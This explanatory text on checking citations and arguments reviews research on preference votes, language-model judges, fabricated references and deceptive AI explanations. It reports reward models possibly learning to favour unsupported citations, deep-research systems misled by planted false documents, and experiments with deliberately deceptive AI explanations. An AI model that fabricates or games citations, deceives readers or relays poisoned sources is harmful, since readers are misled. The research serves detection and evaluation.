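Researchers slightly favoured answers with more supporting citations. An answer with clearly more of them would still lose to an otherwise equal rival 46% of the time. It would therefore often be wrong to treat a single vote, even a specialist's, as a judgement of how well the evidence supports an answer.

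### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They kept 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. Their statistical model extends Bradley-Terry by letting effects vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models. It also adjusts for answer length and for how much content each answer has that the other lacks.

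They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and its diversity would still be 2 if it cited each paper twice.

Researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of votes from the same platform measured something different, which may explain why they found a small positive coefficient for citation count. Once diversity is held fixed, an answer can gain citations by citing the same sources again, as in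 the example with eight. Researchers may like a wide range of sources and find repeated citations distracting.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which researchers who had or were working towards doctorates compared answers from two models. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 11.7 points, while a higher citation count lowered it by 6.5. Citation numbers that didn't match the reference list also lowered it, by 10.1 points. These estimates rest on only 169 comparisons, so their size is uncertain. Neither part of the analysis measured whether the sources supported the text, so readers' preference for diverse citations doesn't show that they preferred well-supported answers.

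### Why the two groups of voters differ

Expertise could explain why researchers penalised irrelevant citations and the public didn't. SciArena identifies papers by author and year, and a specialist who sees a familiar name and date may know what the paper found without opening it. Most people who ask a general question can't tell what a source says from its web address.

Access to sources is a weaker explanation. Hou and colleagues note that the researchers could open the cited papers, but Search Arena's users could presumably open the cited web pages too. Whether people actually opened the sources matters more, and none of the three papers reports how often voters did. The researchers may have been more willing to open them, especially after training, or may have understood more of what they found.

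Answer length could account for part of the Search Arena result even if the voters don't differ. A longer answer usually contains more claims, and so more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones. If users favour long answers, both kinds of citation will appear to make answers more popular. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention adjusting for length in their comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations.

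Yang's analysis of the Search Arena votes gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news source, length predicted which answer won, but the number of citations and the quality and political leaning of the news sources did not. However, citation count did predict votes in the full dataset, even after adjusting for length, and real effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

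SciArena and Search Arena also set up their comparisons differently. SciArena gave both models the same 30 excerpts from papers and converted their answers to plain text, removing bold type and bullet points, so voters had fewer superficial differences to judge by. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching and the answers kept their formatting, so a well-cited answer could also differ from the other answer in many other ways.

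Finally, the labels are not quite comparable. Each platform used a different language model to judge the citations, and SciArena combined irrelevant and contradicting citations in one coefficient. That coefficient could be negative because researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations, even if they didn't mind irrelevant ones.

Expertise and length seem the most likely explanations, and both could contribute. The studies can't separate their effects because none had researchers and members of the public vote on the same pairs of answers.

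### Language models as judges

Votes from researchers are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose between answers instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork. Skywork's developers had trained it specifically as a judge. The models saw the answers but could not open the sources.

On the SciArena pairs, all four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers. Skywork's preference for fewer citations (12.8 points) was much stronger than the researchers', Llama's (2.1 points) was weaker, and the other two models showed no significant preference about the number. On ResearchQA, none of the four penalised mismatches between the text and the reference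 list as the human judges did.

Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists in ResearchQA, without changing the answers, to see what the models would detect. In separate tests, they replaced publication years with future years, replaced them with wrong past years, shuffled the words within titles, and swapped web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links.

Wrong years and shuffled titles reduced the models' preference for an answer by between 5.9 and 20.1 points, so the models do react to the reference list, but not always sensibly. Wrong past years reduced preference more than future years did, although a reader can see that a future year is impossible and would have to look up a past one. Swapped links reduced preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two models. Yet a swapped link is a serious fault for anyone who wants to check a claim,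 because it leads to the wrong paper.

These are fairly small open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest current systems or for judges that can search the web. Zhao and colleagues tested several larger models on SciArena votes. The best agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% for a second researcher from a similar field.

### Training on these votes

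Developers also use votes to train language models. They first train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, often using the Bradley-Terry equation. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Training can therefore encourage any feature that is correlated with winning votes.

If a reward model learned the pattern in the Search Arena votes, it would score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one. Supporting citations are harder to produce because the system has to find a page that fits the claim. Training on such a reward could therefore increase the number of citations without making them more likely to support the text. Naboulsi found that asking for citations increased fabrication more in post-trained models than in untuned ones, which would be consistent with this effect, though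 that study did not trace the increase to votes.

Researchers' votes would provide a better signal, since researchers favour answers with supporting citations and mark down those with irrelevant or contradicting ones, but the signal is weak. Replacing the researchers with models like the four that Hou and colleagues tested would introduce other preferences, including some for reference lists that merely look right.

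These results are correlations, but that matters less here because a reward model can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences, as Hou and colleagues point out. If people vote for thorough answers, and thorough answers happen to have more citations, a reward model trained on those votes can learn to favor citations even if the citations didn't affect the votes.

They recommend giving human judges explicit criteria for citations and tools that display the relevant passage from each source. For model judges, they suggest similar criteria and access to the cited documents. They did not test whether either measure would change the votes.

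## Checking whether a cited source supports the sentence

The verdict column for the quiz passage is still empty, and a reader has to open the two sources to fill it in. The table lists five questions to ask about each citation. The times are rough estimates for a short research article.

| Question | What to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link or search for the exact title, then compare the authors, journal and year. | Under a minute |
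| Where is the relevant passage? | Search the document for a number or an unusual word from the sentence. | One to five minutes |
| Does the passage say what the sentence says? | Read the passage and the paragraphs around it. | One or two minutes |
| Does the sentence keep the source's population, size of effect and degree of certainty? | Compare who took part, how large the effect was and how confidently the source reports it. | Two to ten minutes |
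| Is the source reliable, and independent of the other sources? | Look at how the source reached its result, whether the publisher has retracted it, and whether the other sources use the same data. | Ten minutes to several hours |

The cheap questions come first, and a reader can stop as soon as a citation fails one of them.

### From the reference to the evidence

To check that a reference is genuine, it is safer to find the paper itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site, than to rely on a familiar title or a Google Scholar listing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue whose listed authors were all wrong. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other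 papers cite them.

A dead link doesn't prove that a model invented the source, because real pages go offline. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it didn't. Anyone can run the same check in a few seconds.

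Some citations are too vague for a reader to trace. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports that 34 of the 40 citations from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were general mentions of a guideline without the details needed to identify it. If a paywall blocks the full text and the abstract doesn't show whether the source supports the sentence, the right verdict is "not checked" rather than "unsupported".

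Once you have the passage, you can check the citation by putting "According to this source" in front of the sentence and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. A page on the right topic can easily fail this test. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) gave it to the people who judged citations for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

A source can also seem to support a sentence that leaves out an important limit on the source's finding. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 reporting that addiction to narcotic drugs was rare among hospital patients with no history of addiction. The letter has been cited more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. According to a 2017 analysis discussed in the paper, fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the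 letter covered only hospital patients, although much opioid addiction begins with use at home. Readers can easily confirm that the letter exists and contains the sentence about addiction, but they will find the fault only if they compare the patients in the letter with the people the citing sentence describes. Comparing the source with the sentence also shows whether a "may" has been changed to a "does".

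### The two sources in the quiz passage

Suppose both invented sources exist and match their references. Source 1 reports a trial with 120 pupils. A search for "120" leads to a paragraph reporting that the pupils who took weekly quizzes scored 9 points higher than those who reread their notes. Sentence 2 describes this result accurately.

According to the same paragraph, the test took place on the same day as the studying. Sentence 2 is consistent with that, so the citation still supports it. But the timing belongs in the verdict column, because the opening definition of durable learning suggests a later test.

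Source 2 is a survey of adults' study habits. It didn't measure scores, so it can't confirm the difference in scores that sentence 3 claims. A reader who only glanced at the title might accept the source because it concerns adults and studying. Sentence 3 may still be true, and another study may support it.

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition of durable learning | Needs no support as a definition |
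| 2. Pupils who took quizzes scored 9 points higher | Supported, for a test on the same day |
| 3. A second study confirms this in adults | Not supported, because the source measured no scores |
| 4. Schools should replace homework with quizzes | Not supported; it has no citation of its own, and the one remaining study didn't test homework |

### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang summarise verdicts like these with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that their citations fully support. For the quiz passage:

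precision = 1 supporting citation / 2 citations = 50%

recall = 1 supported sentence / 3 sentences needing support = 33%

Either measure can look good in a badly cited text. If a writer cited every page on the internet after each sentence, recall would be high and precision very low. If a writer gave one good citation and left twenty other claims bare, precision would be 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two in a score called F1, which is low if either of them is low:

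F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The quiz passage has an F1 of 40%.

Some sentences need two sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one citation for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. A source that supports only half of a sentence doesn't count if the other half has no support, or if another citation already supports the whole sentence.

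Recall depends on which sentences a reader counts. Liu and colleagues count nearly every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Counting the definition in the quiz passage would lower its recall to 1 in 4, while ignoring the recommendation instead, as a fact-checker might, would raise it to 1 in 2. Neither measure gives extra weight to the conclusion, so the verdicts on individual sentences are still worth keeping.

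### What people found in 2023

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They asked each system 1,450 questions in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. On average across the systems, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The annotators also rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

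| System | Precision | Recall | Fluency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

The system with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful, and the one with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They don't report a correlation between precision and fluency, but the averages in the table imply one of about −0.84.

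These correlations come from only four systems. Even if fluency and precision were unrelated, a sample of four systems would show a correlation of at least 0.84, positive or negative, about one time in six. The differences in fluency are also tiny. Comparing systems doesn't show that the more fluent answers within one system have worse citations.

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the result for usefulness. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was little help. A system that copied less closely could write an answer that seemed more relevant but was less well supported by its sources.

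### Search assistants and deep-research systems

The systems in that study are now outdated. Current products include search assistants, which look up pages while answering a question, and deep-research systems, which run many searches and write a long report. Their links mostly work. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems, most of them from 2025, and found that between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were dead and had no archived copy. They counted these links as hallucinated and consider the figures lower bounds, although the count would also include real pages that the archive never saved.

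The two deep-research systems did worse on average than the eight search assistants (10.7% against 4.8%), mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode, at 13.3%. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, lower than that of most of the search assistants. Bad links seem fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links as they worked, under 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead.

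Lack of support is a much bigger problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited reports. A program paired sentences with their citations and tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The table shows five of the eleven commercial models, including those with the best and worst scores for factual support.

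| Model | Link opens | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked on GPT-5.4's citations and skimmed the pages would almost always find that the links worked and the pages were relevant. But more than half of the citations did not support the claims they were attached to.

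When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' use of search tools from 2 to 150 times, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topical relevance stayed above 92%. They think the models lose track of which information came from which source when they combine more material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through systems in which several agents share the research. In the two systems with stronger models, the coordinating agent mainly made citation errors, while the system with a smaller model invented content at every stage.

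Onweller and colleagues' scoring is strict in two ways that could make support look worse than it is. They counted a citation as failing if the judge was uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the 74.5% from 2023, which came from human judges and different questions, so they don't show that citations have become less accurate. Models released since the study may do better.

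### Invented references in published papers

Some errors reach journals even after human authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to catch them. An audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, his team verified 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

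Invented references are quickly becoming more common. According to an audit reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, estimated the number of invented references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). They extracted 111 million references and searched for each title in scholarly databases. Some real references always fail to match, because of formatting errors or obscure publications. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers treated the increase over the earlier level as invented references, without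 deciding which ones were invented.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that by August 2025, invented references had reached 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few among many real ones, so finding that most of a paper's references are real doesn't guarantee that the rest are. Journals caught few of the invented references. When the researchers followed bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% were still there.

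The two audits' estimates of how common invented references are differ widely. Papers in the Cornell sample from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% amounts to about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Columbia Nursing's estimate for early 2026 is about 57 per 10,000 papers.

Their methods explain at least part of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* audit verified references that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. An invented reference may often have neither, and the audit would miss it, so the *Lancet* count is probably too low. The Cornell method can catch such references, but it would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, and the assumption that there were none is hard to test. Both found that the steepest rise began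 in mid-2024.

Smaller audits confirmed invented references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in about 300 of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 invented references in 14 papers, and the number of such references at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

All of these audits check only whether a source exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues think real sources that don't support the claim are more common and harder to detect than made-up ones. Source 2 in the quiz passage would pass all of the audits.

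### What reviewers check

Topaz had a personal reason to investigate. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI tool he was using to polish one of his own papers had inserted an invented reference. The reference got past several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

Peer reviewers often don't check whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who had reviewed for leading conferences in AI and human–computer interaction. The reviewers chose which citations to check and treated the task as less important than judging whether the work was new. They looked most closely at citations behind a paper's main claims, such as the gap in earlier research it aims to fill, and tended to skip background citations. Some said that checking was mainly the author's job. Authors don't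 always check either. Fang and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited.

Fang and colleagues then surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience about the obstacles to checking citations. Lack of time was the most common (87.7%), followed by difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (63.1%). Unfamiliarity with the subject (43.3%) and restricted access to the paper (40.4%) were also common. Of the 188 who had consulted conference reviewer guidelines, only 14 had seen detailed instructions on checking citations.

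Fewer than 5% of the researchers invited to take the survey completed it. People who care about citations were probably more likely to respond, so reviewers in general may have worse habits than the survey suggests.

Reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy also reported checking more of them. Ding and colleagues' explanation, that people check what they distrust, would suggest the reverse. Reviewers who check more citations may trust them more because they find that most are accurate. The survey relied on what reviewers said they did, so it can't show which explanation is right.

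### Where to start when time is short

Checking every link in a long report is rarely practical. In Rao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research reports averaged 113 links, which would take nearly four hours to check at two minutes each.

The best place to start is the citation that the conclusion most depends on. In the quiz passage, that is the citation for sentence 2, because almost nothing supports the recommendation except the trial. The reviewers did something similar with main claims. They also skipped whatever sounded reasonable, which works poorly for AI-written text because an unsupported sentence can sound as reasonable as a supported one.

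Which question deserves the most time depends on how the text was written. If a model wrote it without access to the web, many of the references may not exist, so a quick search for each title can expose many errors. If a system searched the web, the links will mostly work and lead to relevant pages. The reader should then go straight to the cited passage and compare it with the sentence, because Onweller and colleagues found most of the failures at that step.

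After the most important citations, a few chosen at random give a rough idea of the rest. If a share *f* of a report's citations fail, the chance that *n* random checks find no failure is about

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 40% of the citations fail, a reader who checks five will find at least one failure 92% of the time. If 10% fail, the reader will find one only 41% of the time. Five good results make a very unreliable report unlikely, but they don't show that the remaining citations are sound.

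### When the source is wrong

Comparing a sentence with its source won't reveal that the source is wrong. Suppose source 1 turned out to be an advertisement from a quiz software company that had made up the trial. Sentence 2 would still match it word for word, and the passage would have the same citation precision and recall. To notice the problem, a reader would have to ask who ran the trial, how they assigned pupils to the two groups, and whether anyone had published the details.

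Deep-research systems often fail to check whether a source is reliable. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and used a language model to write credible-looking documents supporting it. They then added the documents to the search results of several systems. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when the results included just one of them.

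The document's position in the search results made little difference, and adding more false documents didn't consistently increase the effect. Warning the systems to treat whatever they found as unverified reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim didn't eliminate it either.

This rate doesn't apply to ordinary searches. The documents supported a conclusion tailored to the task, and by default they looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. Zhu and colleagues also guaranteed that the systems would encounter them.

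Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web access all judged it false. Three of those models also powered the research systems that were misled, so they could recognise the false documents when that was their only task. Judging a source separately, before returning to the argument that cites it, may therefore work better than judging both at once.

Several sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the others. In the invented example from the first section, a finding with a ratio of 4 raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a second, independent study has the same finding and also a ratio of 4, the ratios multiply to 16 and confidence rises to 94%. But if the second source is a news report about the first study, it adds no evidence, so confidence should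 stay at 80%.

It can be hard to tell from a list of references whether sources depend on one another, because authors copy claims without returning to the original. Fang and colleagues give the example of "affordance", a term the psychologist James Gibson introduced for what an environment offers an animal. Researchers in human–computer interaction adopted the term from Donald Norman, whose account arguably differed from Gibson's. Norman later published a correction, but authors kept repeating his earlier version.

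## Testing definitions and warrants

Suppose the writer of the quiz passage replaces the survey cited in sentence 3 with a study in which adults who took weekly quizzes outscored adults who reread their notes. Both citations would then be accurate, but a school would still have no good reason to replace homework with quizzes.

The remaining faults are in how the sentences connect. The same-day test doesn't measure durable learning as defined, and no stated warrant links the comparison with rereading to the recommendation about homework.

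### Testing a definition

A reader can start by replacing the term with its definition wherever it occurs. In this passage, "durable" occurs only in the definition, so the reader could delete sentence 1 without changing the argument. But if a longer version added "Quizzes therefore produce durable learning", the substitution would give "Quizzes therefore produce learning that survives a delay", which obviously needs a delayed test. The pupils who took quizzes might be 9 points ahead in the afternoon and level with the others a week later.

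The next step is to check that the term keeps the same meaning throughout. A defender of the passage could say that some time, perhaps an hour, must have passed between the studying and the test, and that this counts as a delay. The definition allows this because it doesn't give a length. But a school that wants durable learning presumably wants pupils to remember the material for an exam or for the following year. A trial with an hour's delay gives that school little reason to change anything, because it doesn't show what pupils remember several months later. The argument seems to work only for a reader who thinks of a short delay when looking at the evidence and a long one when looking at the recommendation, a shift in meaning that logicians call equivocation. The easiest way to catch it is to write a specific length into the definition before going back to the evidence.

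Finally, check that the conclusion doesn't follow from the wording alone. Here is an invented argument that fails:

> Real learning is learning that happens during a test. Homework is not a test, so it produces no real learning.

The logic is valid, and evidence can't refute the first sentence because it only defines a phrase. But the conclusion would follow even if the facts went against the writer and pupils who did homework scored 20 points higher than everyone else, so we can't learn from it what homework does for pupils.

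The argument can still persuade, because "real learning" sounds like something every school should want. The philosopher Charles Stevenson analysed this effect in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938). He distinguished a word's conceptual meaning, roughly what it describes, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the approval, so people come to approve of something else.

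Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, so the word became a compliment. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity declared that imaginative sensitivity was the true meaning of "culture". Listeners who accepted the definition would start to admire imaginative sensitivity as they had admired wide reading, although they had heard no argument that it deserved more admiration. Stevenson noted that words such as "true" and "real" often signal this kind of definition.

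Readers can remove the term's emotive meaning by replacing it with a neutral label. The conclusion then becomes "Homework produces no test-time learning", which follows from the invented definition just as well as the original did but wouldn't persuade anyone to change a timetable. A writer may have good reasons for wanting schools to value one kind of learning over another, but those reasons belong in the argument as claims that readers can question.

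### What the warrant requires

The warrant for sentence 4 depends on the missing fact that weekly quizzes raise scores more than homework does. A little algebra shows how far the trial is from establishing it. Let *Q*, *H* and *R* be the average scores that the same pupils would get on the same test after weekly quizzes, homework or rereading. The trial estimates *Q* − *R*, but the recommendation depends on *Q* − *H*:

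*Q* − *H* = (*Q* − *R*) − (*H* − *R*) = 9 − (*H* − *R*)

The passage doesn't give *H* − *R*, the advantage of homework over rereading, and the trial is compatible with all three of the following cases. If homework in these schools consists of rereading notes, the advantage is zero and quizzes keep their full 9-point lead. If the advantage is 5 points, the lead shrinks to 4. If it is 12 points, replacing homework with quizzes would lower scores by 3.

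The comparison with homework is only one of the things that would have to be true for the recommendation to hold.

| What would have to be true | What the passage and its first source offer |
|---|---|
| Homework beats rereading by less than 9 points | Nothing |
| The advantage of quizzes lasts long enough to matter | A test on the same day |
| Quizzes would work about as well in other schools | One trial of 120 pupils, and a study of adults |
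| Homework has no other benefit worth keeping | Nothing |
| Schools have to choose between quizzes and homework | Nothing |

Every warrant rests on further assumptions, so this list could go on forever. A reader can reasonably stop at the conditions that an informed opponent of the recommendation would raise. For example, a headteacher might well ask what pupils would lose without homework, but nobody would ask whether the pupils in the trial could read.

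### Counterexamples and rival conclusions

Readers can test a warrant, once they have written it out, by describing a situation in which the grounds are true and the claim is false. For the quiz passage, this could be a school where homework means solving practice problems and pupils learn more from it than they would from a weekly quiz. Both studies could be accurate and the recommendation would still be bad advice for that school.

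Any possible counterexample defeats an argument meant to prove its conclusion with certainty. But most practical arguments establish only a presumption, so a counterexample to them also has to be reasonably likely. Toulmin's Harry might have become an American citizen, but we can still fairly presume that he is British. The counterexample of the school with practice problems does more damage to the quiz passage because so many schools set such homework.

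It also helps to ask what else the same grounds would support. Here are three rival conclusions:

- Pupils who revise by rereading their notes should test themselves instead.
- Schools should add weekly quizzes and keep homework.
- Researchers should compare quizzes with homework before schools change anything.

The first is closest to what the trial measured. The second is a strong alternative to the passage's recommendation, particularly if pupils in both groups were also doing their usual homework. The trial would then show that quizzes help pupils who have homework, which supports adding quizzes more than replacing anything with them.

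The ratio from the first section can compare two rival policies. Here it is the probability of the trial's result if replacing homework were the better policy, divided by the probability of that result if adding quizzes were better. Quizzes would probably beat rereading in either case, so the ratio is close to 1. The trial therefore gives a reader who already preferred one policy no reason to change their mind.

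The tests also show how to rewrite the conclusion so that the evidence supports it: "Weekly quizzes may help pupils score higher than rereading does, at least on the same day." To keep the original recommendation to abolish homework, the writer would need a trial that compared quizzes with homework and tested pupils weeks or months later.

### Readers and explanations

Experiments on AI explanations suggest that readers often accept reasons without testing them. In the experiments below, an explanation is any detail given in support of an answer, so the explanations combine grounds, warrants and sometimes simple repetition.

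In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta before giving their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, and half included three links to web pages. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

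| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore between rows. Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79%, and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

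Part of this effect may come from length. An unexplained answer was a single sentence, so adding an explanation also made the response longer and more detailed. The experiment can't show whether participants responded to the reasons or just to the extra text.

Sources raised participants' agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, at least when there was no explanation. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike the random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so a participant who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so clicking may not account for the whole difference.

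In an earlier part of the study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size without stating the assumption. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only after checking sources.

### When the explanation contradicts the answer

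Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can see from these two numbers that Brazil has about half.

Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, even though Theta's own explanations ruled them out. They agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies can reduce over-reliance, and 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. But the contradictions seem to have removed the persuasion that an explanation adds, without making people much more sceptical than they would have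 been of an answer alone.

The researchers didn't create the contradictions or assign them at random. They occurred in the explanations for three of the twelve questions, and those three may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Even so, these were easy cases, because the explanations were short and required no special knowledge. The quiz passage doesn't contradict itself, but its grounds are about something other than its claim, which is probably harder to notice.

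### Whether the reasons connect

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing warrants. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model.

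Danry and colleagues report that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so most of the effect came from the verdict. They also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, though they hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

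Before the experiment, the researchers judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. Deceptive explanations for false headlines produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower when they were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. This suggests that readers sometimes notice when reasons don't support a conclusion, but not reliably.

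An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes the explanations. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's supporting explanation described a bus tour for a different campaign. The researchers classed this as invalid because the tour could exist without the event. Another false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The explanation described this as a compelling example of the internet's power and stated that Musk had offered to buy Facebook. The researchers classed that as valid, although it gives no reason to believe the headline and leaves out the plan to delete the company.

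Some of the "valid" explanations mostly repeated the headline, and some of the "invalid" ones changed the subject. Readers may therefore have preferred explanations that stayed on topic, without examining the logic. The set also contained only 28 headlines, about half of them false, and the analysis treated the thousands of ratings as independent, so a few unusually weak explanations could have produced the difference.

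In a further analysis in the 2024 version, the researchers asked GPT-4, a later model, to estimate how likely the public would be to think that each statement in an explanation supported the verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores changed beliefs more, for both true and false headlines. GPT-4's estimates of whether people would think the statements were true had no significant relationship with belief. If these estimates are accurate, whether statements seem to support the verdict matters more than whether they seem true. However, the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results, and a model's estimate of public opinion is a weak measure.

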